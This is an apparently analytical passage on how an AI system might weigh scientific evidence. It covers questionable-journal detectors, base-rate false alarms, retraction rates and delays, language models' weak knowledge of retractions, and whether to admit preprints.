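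On those figures, 76% of the flags were right, but the tool found only 38% of the questionable journals. Acuña told Beadle, in *AI helps spot 1000 questionable journals*, that the false positive rate was 24%, meaning the share of flagged journals that were legitimate. The tool flagged a much smaller share of all legitimate journals, about 3%. Users can adjust the threshold to get fewer false flags but miss more questionable journals, or the reverse. Acuña, who founded a company that develops research-integrity software, still wants people to make the final decision.

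The 345 legitimate journals may well be ones that publish researchers from poorer countries and newer universities. These researchers tend to have fewer citations even when their work is sound, and their journals have less money for a professional website. The tool treats it as a warning sign when a paper's last author, often the head of the research group, has a low h-index, a measure of how much someone has published and how often others cite it. Jennifer Byrne, a research-integrity specialist and one of Richardson's co-authors, told Lius that some researchers publish in questionable journals because they can't afford the fees at mainstream ones. Good papers can therefore appear in bad journals. Byrne worries more about problematic journals that look respectable and belong to reputable publishers, which a screen based on appearances is likely to pass.

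### Detecting suspect papers

Checking each paper separately avoids blaming a whole journal for a few bad papers. The Problematic Paper Screener, a public website started by the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac and colleagues, searches papers for "tortured phrases", which are odd substitutes for standard terms, such as "bosom peril" for "breast cancer". They appear when someone tries to hide copying by running the text through software that swaps in synonyms. Few honest authors would write such a phrase by accident, so it is strong evidence of a problem.

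Richardson and colleagues also used the screener's data to identify 183 engineering and computing conferences with an unusually high number of papers containing tortured phrases. At least seven conference series had this problem every year they ran. But the screener detects only one way of disguising text, and a modern language model can reword a paragraph without producing such phrases.

*Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* describes other tools, such as Imagetwin and Proofig, which find duplicated or altered images, and Statcheck, which recalculates reported p-values. These tools probably wouldn't flag a typical NHANES paper, which has real data, no laboratory images and correct arithmetic.

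Chen and colleagues trained Pub-Guard-LLM, a language model, on 10,000 biomedical articles to predict whether a journal will retract a paper. It reads the title and abstract, along with ratings of how well known the authors, their institutions and the journal are. Its F1 score averaged 76.2 out of 100 over five test sets, with 68.6 on the general one. Without the ratings, the average fell to 66.5.

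The ratings help partly because a low reputation counts against a paper in the model's predictions. Chen and colleagues compared the model's predictions for articles on similar subjects and detected bias against low-ranking journals in 46% of the 2,192 articles they checked, and against less-cited institutions in 13%. They also had two versions of the model generate arguments for and against each paper and a third make the decision. This reduced total bias cases by about 30% and lowered F1 by less than three points, but cases of bias against little-known authors and institutions increased.

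Retraction is also an imperfect measure of fraud. Journals retract some papers for honest mistakes and fail to retract many mill papers, including about two-thirds of those in Richardson's image network. A model trained on retractions learns to identify the papers that journals have retracted, and will classify a mill paper as sound if nobody has noticed it yet. Chen and colleagues say that nobody should use Pub-Guard-LLM to reject manuscripts automatically or to accuse researchers of misconduct.

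### False alarms when mill papers are rare

Even a detector with none of these problems would raise many false alarms. Suppose that 2% of papers come from mills, the top of a range that Chen and colleagues cite for papers published in 2022. Suppose also that a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags only 5% of genuine papers. Among 10,000 papers, 200 come from mills and 9,800 are genuine. The detector flags 180 of the mill papers and 490 of the genuine ones, so the chance that a flagged paper really comes from a mill is

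$$\frac{0.90 \times 0.02}{0.90 \times 0.02 + 0.05 \times 0.98} = \frac{180}{670} \approx 27\%$$

The detector is unlikely to flag any given genuine paper, but genuine papers outnumber mill papers 49 to 1, so nearly three-quarters of the papers it flags are genuine.

Published scores can overstate how often a detector's flags would be right in practice, because developers usually test detectors on sets with far more bad papers than the literature contains. Retracted articles made up 22% of Pub-Guard-LLM's general test set, on which Chen and colleagues report an F1 score of about 0.69. The detector would get that score if it caught 69% of the retracted articles and 69% of its flags were right, which would mean it wrongly flagged about 9% of the sound articles. At the same error rates, only 13% of its flags would be right in a set with 2% bad papers.

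The base rate also differs between fields. Richardson and colleagues found that retractions peaked at about 4% of papers on microRNAs (small molecules that regulate genes) and cancer, but reached only about 0.1% of papers on the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9. If a fifth of the papers in a field came from mills, 82% of the first detector's flags would be correct. A developer could reasonably set a stricter threshold for such fields, though this would put honest researchers in those fields at a disadvantage.

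Excluding every flagged paper would still clean up the literature. In the example, the share of mill papers would fall from 2% to 0.2%, though 5% of the genuine papers would be lost too. That may be acceptable for a question with hundreds of studies. The loss matters more where only one or two papers exist, and more still if the false alarms fall mostly on researchers in poorer countries, who may have done the only studies of a local disease or treatment. A detector could also come to penalize papers for their authors' nationality. Of the 316 formulaic NHANES papers from 2021 to 2024 that Suchak and colleagues found, 292 had a primary author in China, but that doesn't show whether a particular Chinese study is sound.

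An AI system should therefore drop its presumption in favour of a journal's papers if there is good evidence that the journal doesn't review them, because that presumption comes from review. It should also drop the presumption for any paper that contains tortured phrases or someone else's images. A classifier score is much weaker evidence, and the system should respond to it only by looking for support from another team with different data. If it finds some, it can cite that work instead of the flagged paper. If it finds none, it can say that the claim rests on a single unconfirmed study, but it shouldn't tell the user that the study is fraudulent, because in the example that would be wrong 73% of the time.

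## Checking for retractions

A retraction is a decision that a journal has already made, usually after hearing from the authors, whereas a classifier score is a guess about a paper. A program can look up a retraction almost instantly, so any version of the publication rule should include this check. But finding no retraction is weaker evidence that a paper is sound than it might seem, because journals retract few papers and often take years to do it.

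### How many papers journals retract

Retraction Watch, a news site about problems in published research, runs a database that held over 64,000 retractions in spring 2026. The number of retractions per year rose from 1,113 in 2014 to 5,454 in 2022, according to Mother Jones' *Why Are So Many Studies Being Retracted?* It passed 10,000 in 2023, largely because of mass retractions by the publisher Hindawi, and was above 5,000 in 2025.

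Retractions have increased partly because journals publish more papers. *The Retraction Epidemic in Science Across Publishers, Fields, and Countries* (Venturini, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) therefore calculates the share of each year's papers that journals later retracted. It covers 107 million papers published from 1992 to 2021, of which about 31,000 had been retracted. The share doubled about every 5.6 years and reached 0.12% for papers published in 2021. Other estimates differ partly because they cover different fields and periods. *Prevalence and Trends in Global Retractions Explored Through a Topic Lens* (2025) cites earlier figures of 0.02% to 0.08%, and an annual rate above 0.2% in 2022.

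Nobody knows how much of the increase in the retraction rate comes from worse research and how much from people looking harder for problems. Retraction Watch told a congressional hearing in April 2026 that the increase was a sign of progress, but that journals still retract too few papers and take too long. Differences between fields are just as hard to interpret. Venturini and colleagues found that computer science had about 4.5 times the overall rate in 2021, but they warn that databases cover its conference papers inconsistently, which may inflate the figure.

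These rates are all far below the failure rate of about half in the SCORE replications. Most of those failures would not justify a retraction, since an honest study can produce a fluke. So an AI system that checks only for retractions will miss most of the published claims that are wrong.

### Retraction delay in four cases

Retraction delay is the time between a paper's publication and its retraction. Venturini and colleagues found a median delay of about two years for papers published in the last decade of their data, compared with about 21 years for papers published in 1992. They take this as a sign that detection has become faster, but some of the fall is an artefact, because a paper published in 2018 can't yet have a delay of 21 years. Palmer reports in *Retractions Occurring More Quickly* that a 2013 study with the same problem found an average delay of about 50 months before 2002 and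 24 months afterwards. Palmer adds that the researchers acknowledged that journals might not yet have recognised some recent papers that needed retracting.

The delay also varies widely between papers. In February 1998 Andrew Wakefield and colleagues described 12 children in *The Lancet* and suggested a possible link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and a syndrome of bowel disease and developmental problems, including autism. Ten of his co-authors withdrew that interpretation in 2004, but the journal retracted the paper only in February 2010, after Britain's medical regulator found that Wakefield had acted dishonestly. A Danish study of more than half a million children, published in 2002, had already found no increase in autism among those vaccinated.

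In December 2010 *Science* published a paper online in which Felisa Wolfe-Simon and colleagues reported that a bacterium from a Californian lake could build arsenic into its DNA in place of phosphorus, which all known life uses. Two teams published contrary evidence in the same journal in 2012. *Science* retracted the "arsenic life" paper in July 2025, over the authors' objections. The editors said that the experiments did not support the conclusions, but they did not allege misconduct.

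In March 2020 Philippe Gautret, Didier Raoult and colleagues reported that hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, cleared the coronavirus from patients faster. Their study had 36 patients, and the journal accepted it within about a day. That June, researchers running a large randomised trial in Britain announced that the drug did not reduce deaths. The journal retracted the paper in December 2024, citing concerns about ethical approval and methods.

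The Surgisphere papers had the opposite history. In May 2020 *The Lancet* published an analysis of about 96,000 supposed patients, using data from Surgisphere, a small American company that claimed to hold records from hundreds of hospitals. The paper linked hydroxychloroquine to higher death rates, and the World Health Organization paused its trial of the drug. Readers soon noticed that the data included more deaths in Australia than the country had recorded. The company wouldn't give independent auditors the full data, so *The Lancet* retracted the paper at the request of its other authors. *The New England Journal of Medicine* retracted a second paper based on Surgisphere data the same day.

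| Paper | Published | Retracted | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arsenic life, *Science* | December 2010 | July 2025 | 14 years 7 months |
| Wakefield, *The Lancet* | February 1998 | February 2010 | About 12 years |
| Gautret, hydroxychloroquine | March 2020 | December 2024 | 4 years 9 months |
| Surgisphere, *The New England Journal of Medicine* | 1 May 2020 | 4 June 2020 | 34 days |
| Surgisphere, *The Lancet* | 22 May 2020 | 4 June 2020 | 13 days |

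Strong contrary evidence was available years before each of the three slow retractions. A system that waited for the journal to retract the paper would have kept treating the arsenic life claim as reasonable for 13 years after two teams failed to confirm it. A search for later studies of the same claim would have found the problem much sooner.

The Surgisphere case also shows why a retracted claim should not be assumed false. The *Lancet* paper had found no benefit from hydroxychloroquine, and the British trial soon reached the same conclusion with real patients. The retraction removed one piece of evidence, so the claim had to be judged on the rest.

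### Papers still awaiting retraction

At any moment the literature contains papers that journals will retract but haven't yet. If the flow is steady, their number is the yearly flow multiplied by the mean delay. UA.News' *National Academies call for faster research corrections and retractions* gives both figures, from a November 2026 report by the US National Academies, which advise the government on science. Journals retracted more than 5,000 papers in 2025, and the average delay is almost 2.4 years:

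$$5{,}000 \times 2.4 = 12{,}000$$

The calculation needs the mean delay. The median of two years would give only 10,000, because it ignores how long the slowest papers wait.

The flow isn't steady either. If the retracted share of papers doubles every 5.6 years and the number of papers doubles about every 15, the number of papers that journals will eventually retract doubles about every four years. More papers are then joining the queue than leaving it. If every paper waited exactly 2.4 years, the queue would hold

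$$5{,}000 \times \frac{2^{2.4/4} - 1}{(\ln 2)/4} \approx 15{,}000$$

That assumes growth has continued at the same pace since 2021, which the drop after 2023 makes uncertain. Either way, the risk to any single answer is small. If an AI cites ten new papers, each with a one in 830 chance of later retraction, the chance that journals will retract at least one is about 1%, but a popular chatbot answers enough questions for that to happen often.

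Papers that deserve retraction but never get it probably far outnumber those that are retracted. In a well-known study of biomedical papers, cited in slides from a National Academies meeting, 3.8% contained problematic figures, and at least half of those showed signs of deliberate manipulation. That would be about 1.9% of papers, or 16 times the share that journals retracted from 2021. The comparison is rough because the study covered only papers with certain kinds of image, and some manipulated figures may not affect the conclusions. Ivan Oransky, who cofounded Retraction Watch, told WPR, a public radio network in Wisconsin, that the most likely outcome for a scientist who commits fraud is "a long and productive career".

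Even when somebody reports a problem, the journal may not act. Bik (2026), a specialist in image manipulation, posted notes from a conference talk whose speaker had reported 25 papers to journals. Two and a half years later, the journals had retracted 19, ten of them within the first year. They had corrected one and attached an expression of concern (a formal warning to readers) to another. The other four had no notice. Some editors had replied that the authors said nothing was wrong.

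Outsiders can't tell how much of the usual delay comes from journals and how much from nobody having noticed the problem. *NASEM敦促学术期刊更快纠正错误* (文, 2026), a Chinese summary of *Nature*'s coverage of the National Academies report, says journals seldom disclose when they first heard about a problem. The report recommends that they start. *Corrections and Retractions*, the National Academies' summary of the report, gives a suggested schedule of four weeks to assess a concern, 12 weeks to publish at least an interim notice or reach the decision stage, and 25 weeks to resolve most cases.

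The National Academies postponed that report's release by five days and corrected errors in its references. Their *Statement on Publication of New Report* (2026) explains that some references gave authors the wrong first names, and that staff had added references during revisions after peer review without a final check.

### Citations after retraction

Some people continue to rely on papers after they are retracted. In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025) summarise earlier research showing that new citations tend to fall after a retraction but don't stop, and that most of the remaining ones are positive. Citations in policy documents follow a similar pattern.

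Tzu-Kun Hsiao and Jodi Schneider examined 13,252 passages in biomedical papers that cited an article after its retraction, and reported in 2021 that only about 5% acknowledged the retraction. Even well-publicised retractions often go unmentioned. For *Science*, the journalist Charles Piller checked 200 papers that cited the Surgisphere studies and found that more than half used them as support without mentioning the retractions. Most authors who cite Wakefield's paper do so to criticise it, so its citation count alone would be a misleading measure of support.

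Retracted papers are still cited partly because readers often don't see the retraction notice. A PDF saved before the retraction doesn't change, and some websites that host copies never add a warning. A retracted claim can therefore survive in peer-reviewed papers that haven't been retracted. The publication rule helps here because it requires that a paper tested the claim, so a paper that only cites the claim doesn't count.

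Retracted work also persists in Wikipedia, which many developers use to train language models. In *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025), Haohan Shi and colleagues studied 1,181 citations of retracted papers in the English edition. They classed about 72% as problematic, and these typically went uncorrected for more than three and a half years. Editors took longer to fix citations of papers that had been cited more often in academic work.

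### What language models know about retractions

Thelwall and colleagues tested whether retractions affect a model's judgments of research quality. They chose 217 articles that had attracted a lot of attention online, because the model's training data was most likely to cover the problems with these articles. Journals had retracted most of the articles, and most of the others had a correction or an expression of concern. The researchers gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, each title and abstract and asked it 30 times to grade the quality of the research.

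None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction, a correction or a relevant error, and 73% of the articles received an average grade between "internationally excellent" and "world leading". The researchers also accidentally submitted two retraction notices in place of the abstracts, and these received average grades of 1.01 and 1.13, close to the bottom of the scale. The model therefore graded an article much lower when it was given the retraction notice.

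In a second test they took 61 claims from retracted articles and asked the model ten times whether each was true. About 66% of the replies were at least partly positive. For example, the model endorsed a claim about the earliest species of cheetah, although the fossil behind it was a forgery and the journal had retracted the article in 2012. It was more careful about some health topics and consistently doubted three claims related to COVID-19. They didn't compare the results with claims from sound articles, so the test can't show whether a retraction lowers the model's confidence. Also, some of the 61 claims may be true.

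Those results left open whether the model had information about the retractions but omitted it. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) tested this by asking three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, whether 161 prominent articles had been retracted. He gave them each article's title and abstract. Journals had retracted all 161 before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' training data ended. OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B identified 29 as retracted, Google's Gemma 3 identified 25 and DeepSeek R1 identified 19, so the models missed 82% to 88% of the retractions.

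Asking all three models wouldn't have helped much. All three correctly identified the same 14 retracted articles, when less than one would be expected by chance, and all three missed another 125. Even when a model correctly identified a retraction, it usually gave a wrong or very general reason.

The models rarely made the opposite mistake of calling a sound article retracted. Thelwall also tested them on 34,070 sound articles from eight journals. Given only the title and abstract, they made 28 false claims of retraction and gave more than 48,000 correct answers, an error rate of about 0.06%. Given the full text, they made 55 false claims, though almost half of the replies were missing or in the wrong format. In some cases a model made up an entire retraction notice, with a journal, a date and a list of plagiarised papers.

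An error rate of 0.06% sounds negligible, but retractions are rare too. Suppose that a model answers questions about a million papers, of which 0.12%, or 1,200, have been retracted. The three models recognised an average of 15% of the retracted articles, which would be about 180 here. They would also wrongly flag about 570 of the sound papers. The chance that a flagged paper is really retracted is then

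$$\frac{180}{180 + 570} = 24\%$$

The real figure is probably lower, since most retracted papers are much less famous than the 161 in the test. A developer should therefore ignore a model's unaided answer about whether a paper was retracted, yes or no, unless a lookup confirms it.

Having a model read the paper for mistakes can't replace the lookup either. Thelwall asked the same models whether the sound articles contained "clear errors". Depending on the model and the journal, the answer was yes for between 58% and almost 100% of the articles with a usable answer. He checked some of these claims by hand and found false alarms, trivial slips and a few plausible problems.

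None of these models could search the web, as many chatbots now can. In 2025, *MIT Technology Review* tested four research tools that could, using questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. Elicit cited five of the papers, Perplexity 11, Ai2 ScholarQA 17 and Consensus 18, and none mentioned a retraction. Consensus then added retraction data from several sources, and in a repeat test it cited only five. The test was small and these products have changed since, but Consensus's improvement suggests that search helps only if the system also checks whether each paper has been retracted.

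### A working check

The first step is to find the paper's DOI, a permanent identifier that most journals assign to each article. Matching by title is less reliable because publishers often add "Retracted:" to a title, and databases handle Greek letters, hyphens and subscripts differently. Matching by DOI can also fail, because some journals publish the retraction notice as a separate document with its own DOI. The program should follow the link from the notice to the article and check any other version of the article it can find.

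It can then query the Retraction Watch data, which is available free from Crossref, the organisation that registers most journals' DOIs. Retraction Watch and The Center for Scientific Integrity's *Supplementary Written Evidence* notes that publishers and reference managers already use the database. OpenAlex, a free index, includes a yes-or-no retraction flag based on the same source. Venturini and colleagues, who used OpenAlex, warn that flags can be missing, late or wrong, and staff at Retraction Watch enter many records by hand. Checking the publisher's page as well would catch some of the gaps.

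The program should run this query when it answers, or at least use a recent copy of the data. At 5,000 retractions a year, a month-old copy is missing about 400, and a model's training data may be a year or more out of date.

The database also includes corrections, expressions of concern and reinstatements, so a paper with a match may still be in the literature. Among the prominent articles that Thelwall and colleagues checked, 26 had been replaced with a new version after retraction and one had been reinstated. The system should use the replacement if there is one. A paper with an expression of concern remains in the literature, but the system should tell the user about the concern.

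The next step is to read the retraction notice for the reason. *Learning from Retractions to Drive Prevention Strategies* (2026), an analysis by the publisher MDPI, attributes 43% of the retractions in 2025 to paper mills or compromised peer review, 23% to manipulated citations and 15% to manipulated images or data. Many papers had several problems, so these shares depend on which problem the analysts considered most serious. Thelwall and colleagues point out that plagiarism, duplicate publication and ethical violations don't necessarily make a finding wrong, whereas misconduct and mistakes can leave it without evidence.

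| Reason for retraction | What remains of the evidence | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| Invented data or manipulated images | None that the system can trust | Drop the paper and look for independent support |
| Honest error | Depends on which results the error affects | Drop the affected results and look for a corrected version |
| Paper mill or compromised peer review | The paper has lost its claim to have passed review | Drop the paper |
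| Manipulated citations | The data may be sound, but the authors or editors are less credible | Look for support from another team |
| Plagiarism or duplicate publication | The original paper may be sound | Cite the original and count it once |
| Ethical violation, such as missing consent | The finding may be sound | Follow a policy that the developer has set in advance |

When a paper's peer review was compromised, the publication rule is stricter than directly assessing the evidence, because it excludes the paper even if the data are good.

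Some retraction notices are too vague to classify. MDPI's analysts say publishers may avoid clear language because they fear legal claims. When a notice is vague, the system should treat the paper as unsupported and tell the user only that the journal retracted it. Guessing at fraud would be unfair to authors who reported their own mistake.

Finally, the system should recheck any claim that rests on the retracted paper, including claims it takes from reviews. Chang Xu and colleagues (BMJ, 2025) found 847 systematic reviews that included retracted trials in their calculations. When they repeated 3,902 of the analyses without those trials, the direction of the effect changed in about 8%, and 16% gained or lost statistical significance. A review's main result can therefore depend on a retracted paper even if the review itself carries no retraction or correction notice.

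On acetaminophen, the system would look up both reviews and then the studies behind them. If a journal retracted one of the 27 studies that Prada and colleagues counted as finding harm, 26 would remain and the answer would hardly change. If it retracted the Swedish study, the system would have to reconsider much more, because that study provides one of the reported associations and some of the best-known sibling evidence.

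## Deciding whether to admit preprints

A preprint hasn't yet received a journal's approval and may never receive it, but anyone can read it, and a chatbot with a search tool can retrieve it. A developer who adopts the publication rule could exclude preprints, admit them on the same terms as published papers, or admit them but label them for the user as work that no journal has accepted.

Excluding preprints follows the rule as worded, but it delays new findings and permanently shuts out sound work that no journal publishes. Treating preprints like published papers removes the delay but largely abandons the rule, because authors can post almost any manuscript that looks like science. Chatbots have repeated claims about bixonimania, an invented disease that originated in two fake preprints. Labeling preprints as not peer-reviewed is a compromise, but the label helps only if users understand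 it.

### How many preprints there are and how long they wait

*Nature* estimates that authors will post more than 900,000 preprints on the most popular servers in 2026, according to a summary in the Russian newspaper Vzglyad, *Число научных препринтов выросло на четверть за год* (2026). That is 25% more than in 2025 and about twice as many as in 2022, though the total counts some preprints more than once because authors posted them on several servers. arXiv, which began as a physics server in 1991 and now also holds much of the computer science literature, passed three million articles in 2026 (Open Access Tracking Project, 2026).

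Some of this growth comes from junk papers. Postings on an engineering preprint server rose from about 640 in 2024 to nearly 1,200 in 2025, and engrXiv (2025), which runs the server, attributes the rise partly to AI-generated spam. Around the middle of 2025, its staff began receiving many papers that were coherent enough to pass a quick check.

Preprint use varies greatly by field. In a 2021–2022 survey that Vzglyad cites, about 65% of physicists and astronomers planned to post most of their future papers as preprints, compared with less than 10% of medical researchers. Sever, who co-founded bioRxiv and medRxiv, the main servers for biology and medicine, writes in *Preprints of pandemic potential* that about 12% of biologists post preprints.

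UA.News' *美国国立卫生研究院提议强制发布预印本*, a summary of *Nature*'s reporting, describes a US National Institutes of Health (NIH) proposal to require researchers it funds to post a preprint by the time they submit the paper to a journal. NIH funding led to between 85,000 and 100,000 papers in 2024, and only 19% of them had a preprint, so the policy could add roughly 70,000 to 80,000 preprints a year. Authors wouldn't have to post an updated version after peer review, so a chatbot could easily find an outdated one.

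Most preprints are eventually published. Abdill and Blekhman, in *Tracking the popularity and outcomes of all bioRxiv preprints*, found that journals had published two-thirds of the biology preprints posted before 2017. One of the paper's reviewers pointed out that the server sometimes fails to link a preprint to its published version, so the true share is probably higher. For clinical studies on medRxiv, *Comparison of Clinical Study Results Reported in medRxiv Preprints* puts the share at about 75%. In computer science, Jialiang Lin and colleagues estimated in 2020 that about 77% of preprints posted on arXiv from 2008 to 2017 had appeared in a journal or at a conference.

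The wait for peer-reviewed publication is usually several months. Dunaief reports in *CSHL's preprint services flooded with research during pandemic* that the median time from bioRxiv to a journal was nine months before the pandemic. The NIH's analysis found that journals usually take at least seven months from submission to publication. Machine-learning conferences typically decide in about four months, but a rejection means waiting for the next conference.

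A system can therefore use a preprint's age to estimate its chance of publication. Suppose journals eventually publish two-thirds of biology preprints, and half of those appear within nine months. A new preprint then has a two in three chance of publication, which falls to one in two if it is still unpublished after nine months.

### How much papers change before publication

An AI system would have good reason to wait for peer review if it regularly reversed the conclusions of preprints. Several teams have compared preprints with their published versions to see how often this happens.

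Clarissa Carneiro and colleagues (2020) measured how fully preprints and published papers report what a reader needs to judge a study, such as how the researchers chose the sample size. They scored random samples of 76 bioRxiv preprints and 76 published papers, then compared 56 preprints with their own published versions. In both comparisons, the published papers reported about five percentage points more of this information. The improvement is real but small, and a fully reported study can still be wrong.

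Conclusions matter more for the publication rule. *Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic* (Brierley, Nanni and colleagues, 2022) compared the abstracts of 184 preprints with those of the published papers. Four people marked every change in meaning. A main conclusion changed in a definite way in 17% of the 87 papers on COVID-19 and 7% of the 97 on other subjects. More than half of the abstracts had smaller changes, such as softer or stronger wording. Only one paper contradicted its preprint.

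The neuroscientist Ruslan Rust and colleagues used AI to compare about 73,000 biomedical preprints with their published versions. Vzglyad reports that the main conclusions changed substantially in 10% of cases. Revisions made conclusions more cautious more often than they made them more confident.

When clinical preprints are published in journals, their numbers change more often than their conclusions. In *Comparison of Clinical Study Results Reported in medRxiv Preprints*, the main numerical results differed between versions in 19% of studies, but the interpretation differed in only 4%. *Comparison of Preprint Postings of Randomized Clinical Trials on COVID-19* covers 119 trials that journals later published. The results for the primary outcome, the main thing a trial sets out to measure, differed in 28% of them. In eight trials, the journal version had a different primary outcome, which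 is worrying because researchers can make a failed trial look successful by switching outcomes. Yet the conclusion changed in only two trials.

*Changes in evidence for studies assessing interventions for COVID-19 reported in preprints* gives the highest estimate, with the abstract's conclusion changing in 24% of 139 studies. That analysis also counted changes between successive versions of the same preprint. In 21% of the studies, the estimated effect moved by at least a tenth or the p-value crossed the threshold for significance. *An evaluation of the preprints* found that authors highlighted different results in the published abstract for 25 of 60 preprints from the 2022 mpox outbreak.

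These estimates range from 2% to 24% partly because the researchers counted different things as a change and partly because early pandemic research was unusually rushed. For an ordinary biomedical preprint that a journal later accepts, a one in ten chance of a change seems a fair estimate. Excluding preprints would therefore often make the user wait nine months for a claim that hardly changes.

A conclusion can pass through review unchanged because nobody noticed the problem, so the similarity between preprints and published papers doesn't show that nine in ten preprints are right. Reviewers missed most of the planted errors, and about half of the published papers in SCORE failed to replicate. The similarity is therefore as much a reason to doubt the publication rule as to accept preprints.

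Peer review may not account for all the changes between a preprint and its published version, because authors also add data, correct their own mistakes and listen to colleagues. Brierley and colleagues cite a survey in which 86% of bioRxiv authors said they had posted their preprint before hearing from the reviewers at their first-choice journal. The rest may have already revised the paper in response to reviews before posting it.

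### Preprints that never reach a journal

All these comparisons leave out preprints that have no published version. Brierley and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is especially narrow, because they included only preprints that journals had published by the end of April 2020. These were 4% of the COVID-19 preprints and 3% of the others posted since September 2019. A paper that gets through review in a few weeks may well have needed fewer changes than most.

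Carneiro's random samples avoid this problem because they were drawn regardless of whether the preprints were later published, and the gap in reporting quality was still only about five points. But we can compare conclusions before and after publication only for preprints that were published.

A rough calculation shows how much the missing papers could matter. Let *s* be the share of preprints that journals eventually publish, *p* the chance that a finding from one of those replicates, and *q* the chance for a finding from the rest. The chance that a new preprint's finding replicates is then

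$$P = s\,p + (1-s)\,q$$

Suppose *s* is two-thirds and *p* is one-half, the rate suggested earlier for a positive finding in a respected social-science journal. If the unpublished preprints are as good as the others, *P* is 50%. If none of their findings replicate, *P* is 33%. These inputs come from different fields, and some unpublished work may be better than average, since authors also abandon sound papers when they change jobs or find no effect. On these figures, an unreviewed finding deserves less confidence than a published one, but the difference is smaller than the difference between a single animal experiment and a large randomised trial.

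### Preprints in the pandemic

Researchers wrote about 125,000 papers on COVID-19 in the first ten months of the pandemic, and more than 30,000 of them were preprints. Universo Abierto's *El aumento de la investigación sobre la pandemia* (2021) contrasts this share with the 3% or 4% that preprints usually make up in the biomedical literature. News coverage introduced preprints to people who had never heard of them.

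The best-known success was dexamethasone, a steroid. In the British RECOVERY trial, 2,104 hospital patients received it and 4,321 received usual care. The preprint, posted on medRxiv on 22 June 2020, reported that 21.6% of the patients on the drug had died within 28 days, compared with 24.6% of the others. By the time *The New England Journal of Medicine* published the paper on 17 July, more complete data had raised the figures to 22.9% and 25.7%, but the estimated reduction in the death rate was still 17%.

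Sever writes that early access to the preprint undoubtedly saved lives. Some of the credit belongs to the researchers' announcement of the result on 16 June, after which British hospitals immediately began using the drug as standard treatment. But the press release gave doctors in other countries little to check. A system that excluded preprints would have had no paper to cite until 25 days after the preprint appeared, while the virus was killing thousands of people a day.

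A preprint on ivermectin, a drug for parasitic infections, shows the opposite risk. Ahmed Elgazzar and colleagues posted it on the server Research Square in November 2020, reporting that the drug reduced COVID-19 deaths by about 90%. In July 2021 Jack Lawrence, a master's student in London, reported that parts of the text were plagiarised and that some patients in the data had died before the study began. Research Square withdrew the preprint that month. Large trials later found that ivermectin did not help COVID-19 patients.

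Excluding preprints would not have fully protected users from the ivermectin claim. Before the withdrawal, two peer-reviewed meta-analyses, which pool the results of several trials, included Elgazzar's data. One of them, by Andrew Hill and colleagues, reported that the drug reduced deaths by 56%. When Hill's team later left out the suspect trials, the benefit was no longer significant. *Reliability of citations of medRxiv preprints in articles published on COVID-19* lists the BMJ, *The Lancet*, *JAMA* and *The New England Journal of Medicine* among the leading medical journals that accept preprints as references. An AI system that excludes preprints still needs to check whether the reviews it cites depend on them.

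Preprint servers filter what they post. Dunaief reports that bioRxiv turned away between 5% and 10% of submissions, and medRxiv closer to 20% to 25%. The staff of medRxiv ask for a statement on ethical approval and decline papers that might cause harm if wrong, which they call "better after peer review". During the pandemic they refused all treatment claims based purely on computer predictions. Screeners don't assess whether a study is right, but rejecting potentially harmful papers removes some of the claims that would be most dangerous in a chatbot's answer. It could also remove a correct warning about an accepted public health measure.

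Sever says that much of the problematic pandemic research appeared in journals, not on preprint servers. He has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the Surgisphere papers support him. An AI following the publication rule would have cited them until they were retracted, but would have excluded the dexamethasone preprint.

### Reviewed papers that nobody accepted

Some papers can no longer be classed as either preprints or publications. eLife's *Annual Report* (2026) marks the third year of a publishing model in which the biology journal does not accept or reject papers after review. The editors choose which preprints to send to reviewers, then publish each one with its reviews and a short assessment. The assessment rates the strength of the evidence in fixed terms, from "inadequate" and "incomplete" through "solid" to "exceptional". The authors can revise the paper or leave it as it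 is.

A system should read the reviewers' assessment of each of these papers, treat "solid" or better as equivalent to publication, and tell the user when the reviewers considered the evidence incomplete. Requiring acceptance would exclude all of these papers, including those with exceptional evidence, while requiring only review would admit papers whose evidence the reviewers called inadequate. The assessment also provides more information than an ordinary journal's acceptance.

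Journals have been slow to copy eLife, perhaps because it lost its impact factor, a measure of average citations that many universities use to judge researchers, as a result of the change. Goodlede's *Preprint-centric publishing model gets major boost* reports that the loss came within two years, and that the European Commission and funders from 11 countries are expanding Open Research Europe, a platform with a similar approach, on a budget of €16 million through 2030. A rule based on acceptance would therefore misclassify more papers in future.

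arXiv has moved in the other direction. In October 2025 its computer-science section began requiring authors of review articles and position papers, which argue for a point of view, to get them through peer review at a journal or conference before posting them. Moderators had previously accepted such papers at their discretion. HKUST Library's *GenAI & LLMs in Scholarly Publications*, from a university in Hong Kong, quotes arXiv's explanation that language models had made papers "fast and easy to write", especially those without new results. 404 Media reports arXiv's complaint that many of the submissions were little more than annotated bibliographies.

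arXiv's peer-review requirement for computer-science surveys doesn't apply to papers that report new research. A survey posted today should therefore have passed review, while a paper reporting an experiment may not have. A program that labels everything on arXiv "not peer-reviewed" will mislabel the survey. The Decoder reports that arXiv may extend the requirement to other fields if they receive similar floods of papers. The Stanford Digital Repository advertised itself to the university's computer scientists as a place to post the papers that arXiv now turns away. It offers DOIs for those papers, so a DOI isn't evidence of review.

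The new requirement would have delayed admitting the paper that defined Overton pluralism. Sorensen and colleagues posted their roadmap, a position paper, on arXiv in February 2024, about three months before ICML accepted it.

### Questions about machine learning

Excluding preprints would do the most damage to answers about AI. Researchers in this field usually post a paper by the time they submit it to a conference, and other teams build on it immediately. Some influential papers remain preprints. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI posted *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which showed that a model's errors fall predictably as developers increase its size, data and computing power. The paper helped persuade companies to spend vast sums on larger models, but it has never appeared in a journal or at a conference. A chatbot that excluded preprints couldn't have cited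 it in 2021 to explain why models were growing so fast.

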